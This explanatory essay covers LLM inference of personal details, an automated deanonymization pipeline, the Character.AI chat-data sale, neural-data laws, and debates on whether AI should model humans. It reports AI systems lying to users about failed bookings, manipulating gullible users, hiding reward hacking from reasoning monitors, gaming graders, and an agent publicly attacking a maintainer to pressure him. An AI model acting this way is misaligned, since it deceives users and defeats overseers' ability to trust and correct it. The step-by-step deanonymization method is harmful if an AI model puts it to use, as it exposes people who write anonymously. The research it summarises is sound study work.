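In the persuasion experiments, researchers gave the machines facts about each person. Outside the laboratory, a language model can often infer such facts from what someone writes, including facts the writer didn't mean to reveal.

### Guessing personal details from ordinary writing

A forum user complains that he always gets stuck at an intersection on his way to work, "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 infers that he lives in Melbourne, where drivers at some intersections make hook turns, which are right turns from the left-hand lane. The example comes from *Beyond Memorization* by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), who tested how often such guesses are correct.

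"Beyond Memorization" (Staab et al., 2023) tested how well language models could infer personal details from 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The researchers read the comments and noted what they could tell about each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Then they gave the comments to nine language models and asked for three guesses at each detail. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2 percent of the time. It did best on sex, at 97.8 percent, and worst on income, at 62.5 percent. It scored 86.2 percent on location and 78.3 percent on age.

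GPT-4's answer counted as right if it matched the researchers' answer, which they hadn't checked with the users. The researchers had also picked forums where people tend to mention personal details, and they scored only the details they were fairly sure of. The test shows that GPT-4 could pick up clues nearly as well as a careful human reader, but many people who post online leave no clue to their location, so the 86 percent figure doesn't apply to all of them.

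The researchers needed about 112 hours to read all the profiles, or 13 minutes each. They estimate that a language model does the job 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. A detective could always have worked out where the man who mentioned the hook turn lived, but doing this for most people would have taken too much time to be worthwhile.

Deleting obvious details from text only partly prevents a model from inferring personal information. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a Microsoft tool that replaces places, names, ages, dates and similar details with asterisks. The tool can remove the word "Melbourne", but it isn't designed to remove indirect clues such as a mention of a hook turn, a driving manoeuvre associated with the city. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 to 55 percent. Accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent for details that people had more or less stated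 outright, but only from 69 to 62 percent for those that were hardest to infer, though there were few of these.

A chatbot can ask questions instead of waiting for clues. The same researchers told GPT-4 to act as a friendly conversation partner while secretly finding out where the user lived, how old they were and their sex. For ethical reasons, they tested this only on other copies of GPT-4, which played the users and had instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59 percent of the time. For sex, they were right 68 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. Real users might be more guarded than the simulated ones, or much less guarded.

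### Finding out who wrote something

A person's age or city rarely identifies them on its own, but a few such details together can. In a country of 60 million people, suppose one person in 100 lives in the same city as a particular woman, one in 200 has her job and one in 60 is her age. If these details are independent, about 50 people fit all three. If she also mentions that she has twins and a greyhound, she might be the only person who fits.

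Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated this kind of search. They found 987 people who had linked their account on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their profile on the professional network LinkedIn. They stripped names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 others. Their system works in four steps:

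1. **Extract clues.** A language model reads everything an account has posted and summarises what it reveals about the writer, such as jobs, places and interests. It also summarises the LinkedIn profile.
2. **Search for candidates.** Another model turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The computer picks the 100 accounts whose numbers are closest to those of the LinkedIn profile.
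3. **Compare.** A cheap language model chooses the likeliest of the 100, or none of them. A stronger model then examines that one pair closely.
4. **Decide whether to answer.** The stronger model rates its confidence, and the system discards any match below a chosen threshold.

A stricter threshold raises *precision*, the share of the system's matches that are correct, but lowers *recall*, the share of findable people it correctly matches.

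| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search followed by comparison | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The comparison step matters most when mistakes are costly. At 99 percent precision, it raised recall tenfold.

In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent a summary of someone's posts and let it search the web for the writer. It correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users and misidentified 25, which is 67 percent recall at 90 percent precision. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

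These people had published their real names on their profiles and had probably been less careful in their posts than someone with something to hide, so Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high. They also tested the agent on real redacted material, interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, it apparently identified nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers couldn't fully verify the matches.

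The risk rises with how much someone posts. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts about films into two profiles, one from a general film forum and one from more specialised forums, and tried to match them. At 90 percent precision, they could link 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned a single film in both places, but 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

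An attacker often has a further problem, which is that the writer may not be on his list of candidates at all. If π is the share of writers who are on it, then:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

*R* is how often the system names the right person when the writer is on the list, and *W* is how often it names the wrong one. *F* is how often it names somebody when the writer isn't on the list. Suppose *R* is 40 percent and both *W* and *F* are 1 percent. If every writer is on the list, precision is 40/41, or about 98 percent. If only one in 100 is on the list, then out of 10,000 writers the system names 40 correctly and 100 wrongly, and precision drops to 29 percent.

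The attacker can compensate by setting a stricter threshold for accepting a match. In a test that matched Reddit users' older posts with their newer ones, Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one writer in 10,000 was on the list, they could still find about 9 percent of those who were, with 90 percent of their matches correct. At that rate, a government that named 1,000 people as its anonymous critics would wrongly accuse about 100 of them.

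Forums could make this harder by limiting how much data anyone can download at once. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies could block it, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Companies have since replaced the models used in the tests with better ones.

A woman might write frankly about her divorce because she thinks nobody knows who she is. A machine that learns her name can connect what she wrote with her employer, her address and everything else on record about her, though the name itself gives no direct insight into her mind.

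### What people tell chatbots directly

People tell AI some things about themselves directly, so it doesn't have to infer them. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The survey found that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must also have had a close human friend. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether the AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to it.

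Some people tell AI things they would hesitate to tell anyone else. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on a survey of young people in 11 countries by the Christian organisation Young Life. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of that group found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* describes a British poll from October 2026 in which more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family.

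Such conversations can reveal far more than a forum profile. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband will probably explain her reasons, her fears and what she has already tried. Park and colleagues built their simulations of people from interviews of about two hours. Users of the companion service Character.AI average two hours a day on it, according to a court filing that Smalley (2026) quotes in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. Much of that time is role-play with invented characters, which may reveal less about a person than an interview does. But someone who has used the service for a year may have given the company hundreds of hours of conversation.

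### The dispute over Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and put its platform up for sale along with its users' conversations. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists or doctors. According to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, the sale would also include each user's profile and internet address, and the company's own inferences about some users, in the form of risk scores for those it had flagged.

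Many Character.AI users had reason to think their chats were private. The company's privacy policy included the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and when users asked the chatbot, it told them it wouldn't share anything without their explicit permission. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that in a test by two consumer groups, a "therapist" character promised that whatever the user shared would stay "just between you and me". The chatbot had no control over the company's records, so it could not guarantee any of this. The privacy policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that Character.AI had changed it in July, when it was already looking for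 a buyer.

The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed the day before Character.AI selected it, and first offered $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract required a court order allowing the chats to transfer "without requiring any further consent", and that Character.AI's privacy promises in the contract would expire once the sale closed. The states argued that the buyer could then ignore the old privacy policy and refuse requests to delete data.

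Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million, or about $1.50 per American account. The bid covered the brand, the app and the AI models as well as the chats. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said that the buyer would not get the accounts or data of users under 18, and that the buyer was committed to maintaining its privacy standards. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8. The court has ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review the sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

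Leaving out users under 18 deals with the states' most alarming objection. Adults' protection would depend on the judge's conditions and the new owner's choices. Some adults will want their chats kept, since they may be attached to a character they have talked to for two years. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggests letting each customer decide whether to opt in, which would suit both these users and those who want everything deleted. Removing names from the chats would be a poor substitute, because Saubestre warns that months of detailed conversation can identify a person without them, and the experiments on Hacker News accounts support her warning.

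### Laws on neural data

Several governments have passed laws to protect mental privacy, but they mostly regulate *neural data*, meaning data recorded from a person's nervous system. Four American states have added it to existing privacy laws:

| State | What counts | Main protection | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system that a company uses, or means to use, for identification | Companies need consent first | August 2024 |
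| California | Measurements of either system, but nothing inferred from non-neural information | Customers can tell a company to limit certain uses | January 2025 |
| Montana | Measurements of either system, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation or movement | Companies need express consent, and separate consent for most sharing | October 2025 |
| Connecticut | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Companies need consent first | July 2026 |

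The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves in the rest of the body. The difference matters for devices such as wristbands that let people control a computer by detecting the electrical signals that move their fingers. Connecticut's definition of neural data leaves out these signals, while California's probably includes them. Montana's is harder to apply because it covers the peripheral nerves but excludes the movement they cause.

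Colorado's condition about identification could exclude many uses of neural data. If a company uses a headset to judge whether its customers are bored, and never tries to identify them from the recordings, the neural data provision may not apply. California's protection is weaker in another way, because customers have to act to limit the use of their neural data. Their right to do so also applies only if the company uses the data to infer things about them.

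No federal law deals specifically with neural data. In September 2025, senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the MIND Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend rules. The study would also cover related data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements, heart rate and voice. The bill wouldn't immediately restrict companies, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

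Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The Supreme Court applied the amendment in 2023 in a case against Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording the brain's electrical activity. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, had bought a headset but couldn't export his own recordings without a paid licence, while Emotiv kept them on its servers. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it made data anonymous before using it for research. The court decided that research required his specific consent and ordered the company to delete his data. It also told Chile's health and customs authorities to examine the headset. The amendment is still in force, but the judgment directly binds only the parties to the case.

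UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation is for governments to protect neural data, and it also addresses other data used to infer mental states. It isn't binding, so its effect depends on the laws that countries pass.

### Whether brain data need special rules

Suppose three companies each conclude that a woman is depressed, one from meditation headset recordings, one from her voice on customer service calls, and one from what she posts and clicks on at three in the morning. If her employer finds out, it makes no difference to her which company it heard from. But only the first company has neural data. California's definition explicitly excludes the data the other two used, and the definitions in Colorado, Montana and Connecticut exclude it in effect.

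The philosopher Daniel Susser and the neuroethicist Laura Cabrera argue in *Brain Data in Context* that brain data isn't different enough to need its own rules, and that improving privacy law in general would do more good. This is the main criticism of neural data laws, and current technology strengthens it. Non-surgical brain decoders still need cooperation and special equipment, while GPT-4 needed only some old Reddit comments to infer things about the people who wrote them. Far more people talk to chatbots than wear headsets, and none of the four states' neural data provisions would cover Character.AI's chats.

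General privacy law covers some of what the neural provisions miss. California counts a company's inferences about someone's "psychological trends" and attitudes as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that customers can ask to see them. Colorado generally requires consent before a company uses other data to infer someone's mental health. European law protects any information about an identifiable person, which Staab and colleagues note includes everything they had GPT-4 guess. So the second and third companies would have some legal duties to the woman. But she would have to know about her profile before she could ask to see it, and she has much less reason to suspect that one exists than if she had put on a headset.

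Defenders of special rules reply that people can't easily control or withhold neural data. The woman can choose not to post about her marriage, but once she is wearing the headset, she can't choose which signals her brain produces. Those signals might show early signs of a disease she doesn't know she has. She also can't know what she is agreeing to, because a recording that reveals little today might reveal a great deal when analyzed with software ten years from now.

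The second half of this reply also applies to writing. The Reddit comments in Staab and colleagues' test dated from 2012 to 2016, when no language model could have read them as GPT-4 did. The people who wrote them had no more idea of what a machine would later find than someone who puts on a headset today. Few people would think of a hook turn as a personal detail, so they also have less control over what their writing reveals than it seems.

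Whether people can withhold data depends more on their situation than on where the data comes from. Someone who meditates with a headset can take it off much more easily than she can stop writing, speaking and using a phone. A paralysed man who speaks through a brain implant can't switch it off without losing his voice. The case for special protection is very strong for him, and it would be strong for a lorry driver whose employer made him wear a drowsiness sensor. It is weaker for most headsets now on sale.

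The lawyer and philosopher Nita Farahany and her colleagues have proposed a broader category, *cognitive biometric data*, which adds measurements such as heart rate and eye movements when someone uses them to infer a mental state. This category would cover data from more sensors but still exclude most writing and clicks. A law covering any data that reveals what people think or want would apply to almost everything, including an online bookshop that recommends a second novel to someone who liked the first.

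Legislators could instead regulate the conclusion, for example by forbidding employers to act on any guess about a worker's mental health. Such a rule would protect the woman from all three companies, but it would be hard to enforce. Hiring software might turn down applicants because of patterns in their writing that are associated with depression, without ever labelling anyone as depressed, and the employer might not know. A rule about headsets is easier to check, because an inspector can see that a company sells them and stores the recordings, but it covers only one way to reach the same conclusion.

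## Whether AI would be safer if it understood people less

Some AI safety researchers have considered building powerful AI that learns as little about people as possible. Kumar and Garrabrant argued in 2019 that this approach deserved more attention, though they didn't consider their arguments decisive. Nearly all the practical safety work at the time involved systems that learned what people want, and the two researchers wanted to know how far the field could get without that.

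### The case for AI without human models

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers asking an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers aren't sure the AI is safe, so they first test it on invented cities. The designs seem sensible and come with plenty of supporting figures. How much this should reassure the engineers depends on whether the AI knows what people find convincing.

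Bayes' rule shows why:

odds(good | approved) = odds(good) × P(approved | good) / P(approved | bad)

Suppose half of the AI's designs are good. If it knows only engineering, reviewers might approve 90 percent of the good designs and 20 percent of the bad ones, since most bad designs have visible flaws. Approved good designs then outnumber approved bad ones 90 to 20, so an approved design is good 82 percent of the time. Now suppose the AI also knows which charts reassure reviewers and which problems they tend to miss, and they approve 95 percent of its good designs and 80 percent of its bad ones. An approved design is then good only 54 percent of the time, so the engineers have learned almost nothing from the review.

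An AI can mislead people without intending to. If it searches for designs that people will approve, some of the designs it finds will be bad but look good, and these may be easier to find than good ones. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which raises his marks but makes them a worse guide to what he knows.

Adding reviewers might not help. If three reviewers each miss a bad design 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But an AI that knew what people in general overlook could produce a design with a flaw that none of them would notice.

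An AI that knew nothing about people could still end up fooling them. If engineers keep adjusting a system until they stop seeing flaws, the flaws that remain may be ones they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this effect is weaker than when the AI has a model of people, because engineers can make only so many adjustments, while the AI can check every design it considers against its model.

They also argue that mistakes in building an AI do less harm if it knows little about people. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the goal, an AI meant to solve puzzles would become useless, but one meant to give people what they want might work out what they most dislike and provide that. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019 while training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A coding error reversed the reward. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text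 very low scores, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when the training had finished.

Someone who wanted something from an AI could threaten whatever it was trying to protect, even if the AI had learned people's values correctly. Detailed models of people also make mind crime, the mistreatment of simulated minds, more likely.

Their remaining argument is that an AI with a good model of human psychology could use it to manipulate people, by predicting which loopholes they would overlook or how they would react if it misbehaved. Anthropic (2026) describes a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. An agent that knew nothing about people would have had no reason to expect this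 to work.

Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". One reader objected that police software for predicting which crimes detectives will solve isn't close to committing the perfect crime. In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant clarified that the worry was mainly that overseers couldn't tell modelling from manipulation, and only partly that one would turn into the other. Garrabrant thought that twenty years of hard work might allow people to check whether an AI was thinking about physics or about humans, but saw no hope of telling whether an AI that was thinking about humans was honestly doing its job or trying to manipulate them. A ban on thinking about humans at all would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulating them.

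### Why useful AI learns about people

Shah agreed that AI is harder to oversee when its work is close to manipulation, and favoured steering it towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But Shah didn't think that building AI without models of humans was a promising plan.

Kumar and Garrabrant had listed several of the difficulties themselves. One is finding a use for such a system. It might prove theorems or design machines atom by atom, but someone would still have to turn those abilities into a better future. Another is giving it instructions. A mayor who asks for a transit system won't think to add that the hospital shouldn't be demolished to build it, and an AI that doesn't model people can't fill in what she left out. A third is that even abstract tasks contain some information about the people who set them. A collection of puzzles, for example, reveals something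 about what the people who wrote it find difficult.

Judging an AI's reasoning as well as its results teaches it more about people. Developers can score a bridge design automatically in a simulation, but to judge how the AI reasoned, they have to rely on human opinions, and the AI will learn about the people who hold them. Shah guessed that this oversight might give a physics AI ten times as much information about humans, though Shah admitted to making up the number. For a marketing AI, it might add 1 percent, because the job already involves so much knowledge of people.

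Developers therefore have to choose between two risks. An AI that gets feedback only on its results may develop ways of reasoning that nobody understands, while one that also gets feedback on its reasoning learns about its overseers. Garrabrant wasn't sure which was worse and wanted researchers to work on both.

Learning from people is also the easier way to build a capable system. Without human examples, an AI might need something like evolution to discover how to reason, which Shah thought would be much harder. There are exceptions in particular fields, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But a company that tried to build a general AI without human examples would have to compete with companies that trained theirs on human text.

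The protection also might not last. An AI that was slightly smarter than people and knew only science would have trouble deceiving anyone, but Shah was more worried about a vastly smarter one. If it had goals of its own, it might want more resources, discover that people controlled them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this approach forever.

The transit example also leaves out the benefits of understanding people. An AI that knows what reviewers like may also know what passengers need, such as step-free stations for parents with prams. If this raised the share of good designs from 50 to 80 percent, an approved design would be good 83 percent of the time, slightly more often than one from the AI that knew only engineering. If the share rose to less than about 79 percent, the engineers would be better off with the AI that knew only engineering.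 So it makes sense to keep an AI ignorant of people when it designs computer chips, because knowing about them would improve its ability to persuade reviewers much more than it would improve the chips, but it makes much less sense when the AI plans the staffing of a care home.

Developers could try to teach the AI about passengers but not about reviewers. This might keep the AI from learning details such as which chart a particular official always asks for. But much of what it learned about passengers would also apply to reviewers, because they are people too.

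An AI that misreads people will also serve them badly, even if it means well. A home assistant for an elderly man should recognise that "I don't want to be a bother" could mean he has fallen and can't get up. To infer what he wants, even from a perfect record of his behaviour, the AI would need assumptions about how people make choices, and it would have few good ones if it knew little about people. But understanding him wouldn't make the AI care about him, just as a con artist may understand his loneliness better than his son does without caring about him.

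### What models learn from user ratings

An AI trained to please its users may learn to recognise which of them it can exploit. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), mainly with a small version of Meta's Llama 3. Other language models simulated the users and gave the model's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process.

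The model had already received safety training and mostly behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that didn't work. Users tended to give a thumbs down when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only 2 percent of the users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. Each conversation included some background on the user, which for the 2 percent implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the background didn't suggest that these users were gullible, as long as something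 else distinguished them.

A simplified version shows why the training had this effect. Suppose each user approves of only one kind of reply:

| What the model does | Share of users who approve |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 98% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful wishes | 2% |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 100% |

If the model couldn't tell the users apart, it would do best by giving everyone sound advice. It gains from harming the susceptible ones only because it can recognise them. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about the paid raters who help to train most chatbots. A model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that nearly everyone shares. None of the users in the booking experiment could see that the tool had failed, so the model didn't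 need to know anything about them individually for its lie to work.

This is some of the best evidence for keeping AI ignorant of people, but it also shows what people would lose. A good therapist needs to notice when a patient believes whatever she tells him, so that she can be more careful with him than with others. A chatbot that couldn't recognise such patients would be unable to target them, but also unable to take extra care with them.

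The users in these experiments were simulated, and real people might be harder to fool. But a milder problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter people and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. The incident is evidence that training on ratings can encourage flattery, but not that ChatGPT singled out vulnerable users.

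Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the manipulation by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking experiment, the filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Mixing in ordinary safety training was less effective, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

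Those tests could be misleading in another way. The model that targeted 2 percent of users scored about the same on them as it had before the training. Even a test that included such users in realistic numbers might miss the problem if it reported only an average, because 98 percent of the conversations would be fine.

### Whether developers can keep an AI ignorant

Developers who didn't want an AI to think about people could penalise it whenever its written reasoning mentioned people. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large scale, but an accident at Google provides an analogy. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task properly) also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

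According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used 61 percent fewer words associated with reward hacking over the course of training, but signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a similar run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

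This was a small run that wasn't part of any released model, but Google cited it in Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Dragan also worked on the user-ratings experiments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by another team, reports a related result with models that anyone can download. With a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning was about solving the problem properly.

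Similarly, an AI that lost points for mentioning people might keep predicting them without writing the predictions down. Enforcing Garrabrant's ban would therefore require checking what an AI was thinking about from its internal activity, which researchers can do only to a limited extent.

Some evidence also suggests that models use their beliefs about their overseers. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's willingness to exploit loopholes in a task depended on its beliefs about who was watching and how capable the grader was. This may not be true of every model. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that teaches a model the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as the user or the law, then checks which preferences it tries to satisfy. They repeat the test on versions of the model from different stages of training to see whether training makes it favour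 the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate their effect on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find it.

Developers could leave a subject out of an AI's training data instead of penalising the AI for thinking about it. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with about 7 billion weights from scratch. These models knew much less about dangerous biology and did as well as usual on unrelated tasks. It was also hard to teach them the missing material afterwards, even with 300 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). But the models could still use the information if someone included it in a prompt.

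Filtering out knowledge of people would be far harder. Only a small fraction of documents deal with dangerous biology, but almost everything people write reveals something about them. Even if a developer deleted every sales manual and psychology textbook, the model would still learn about persuasion from novels and from family arguments on internet forums. Users would also supply the missing information in conversation, as a prompt did in the biology experiment. For example, a user who explains why she is afraid of her boss gives the chatbot most of what it would need to frighten her.

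Kumar and Garrabrant's alternative is to train an AI in a computer-generated world, which would avoid human text altogether. This might be enough for a specialised scientific system. But Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* says that a general-purpose AI must know a fair amount about the world to be of much use, and people are a large part of the world.

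It seems more realistic to keep an AI ignorant of particular facts about its overseers, such as which tests a company runs and where its monitoring is weak. These facts appear in few documents and are among the most useful to an AI that wants to avoid getting caught. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, the researcher Lukas Finnveden accepts that companies may sometimes need to go further and give AIs false information about safety measures. But he thinks they could get most of the benefit by warning an AI that some of what it has read about the measures is false, without revealing which parts. The AI would then be less sure how to evade the measures, and nobody would have deceived it about them.

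### Whether an AI can believe a human promise

Misleading an AI makes it harder to convince it of anything later, and people may badly want it to believe them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that have the wrong goals but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. People might offer these AIs something they want in return for help against more dangerous AIs later on. In Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, an AI would promise to be safe and useful for a fixed period, such as 2026 to 2028, and people would compensate it afterwards if they could verify that it had kept its promise.

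The AI would have good reasons to doubt such an offer. Developers control much of what it remembers and sees, and they routinely test AIs with invented situations. Finnveden gives the example of an AI offered a large payment for evidence that its goals conflict with its developers'. If the offer is only an experiment, an AI that provides the evidence will reveal the conflict and get nothing. Forethought adds that no law forbids defrauding an AI.

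Doubt makes a deal more expensive. Suppose accepting would cost the AI *C*, by its own reckoning, and it thinks there is a probability *q* that people will pay. If it cares only about the average result, it will accept a payment *B* only if:

B ≥ C / q

If *C* is 10 and the AI is 90 percent sure of getting paid, people have to offer about 11. If it is only 10 percent sure, they have to offer 100, which may be more than they have. A reader replying to *Being honest with AIs* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that an AI company couldn't fully compensate an AI for giving up an 80 percent chance of taking over the world. If people could offer at most 50 in this example, they could make no deal with an AI that put the chance of payment below 20 percent, even if they fully intended to pay and the deal would have benefited both sides.

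In this situation, sincere people would be safer if the AI could read them better. The head of the company might mean her promise, but the AI can't inspect her mind to find out.

Finnveden makes three suggestions for companies that want AIs to believe them. The first is to avoid lying to AIs about deals, or testing them with fake offers that resemble real ones. The second is to choose a piece of text, an "honesty string", and use it only alongside true statements. The company would remove it from anything customers typed, so an AI that saw it would know the message came from someone with permission to use it. The third is to compensate AIs that lose out by helping people, especially AIs that someone has deceived. To do this, companies would have to keep copies of the AIs and records of what they saw.

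Forethought has drafted a policy based on these suggestions, with a log of every authorised use of the honesty text and a quarterly public report on whether the company followed its own rules. The company would also promise not to filter its violations of the policy out of the AI's training data. That promise conflicts with keeping an AI ignorant of its overseers, because an AI that knows nothing about how its developers have behaved has no evidence that they keep their promises. An AI might suspect its developers of faking the evidence, but Forethought thinks it plausible that advanced models could tell real internet discussions from invented ones.

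Mind reading would solve only part of the problem. The woman who runs the company could be sincere today and change her mind next year, or lose her job to someone who had never agreed to the deal. After Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, its users could no longer be sure that its privacy promises would outlast a sale. People handle this problem among themselves with contracts. A bank can lend money to someone it can't read because a court will make him repay it. Another reader on LessWrong wouldn't lend anyone a million dollars on good faith alone, and thought that high stakes call for "a contract with real bite to it". If courts or independent trustees could enforce promises to AIs, AIs could have more reason to trust people even if they couldn't read them any better.

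People would need some assurance from the AI too. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that humans often keep their word because evolution gave them an instinctive distaste for lying and cheating, and that training is unlikely to give AIs the same instinct. Nardo's proposal protects people by having them pay only after they have checked that the AI behaved, but the AI then has to do its part first and trust them for years.
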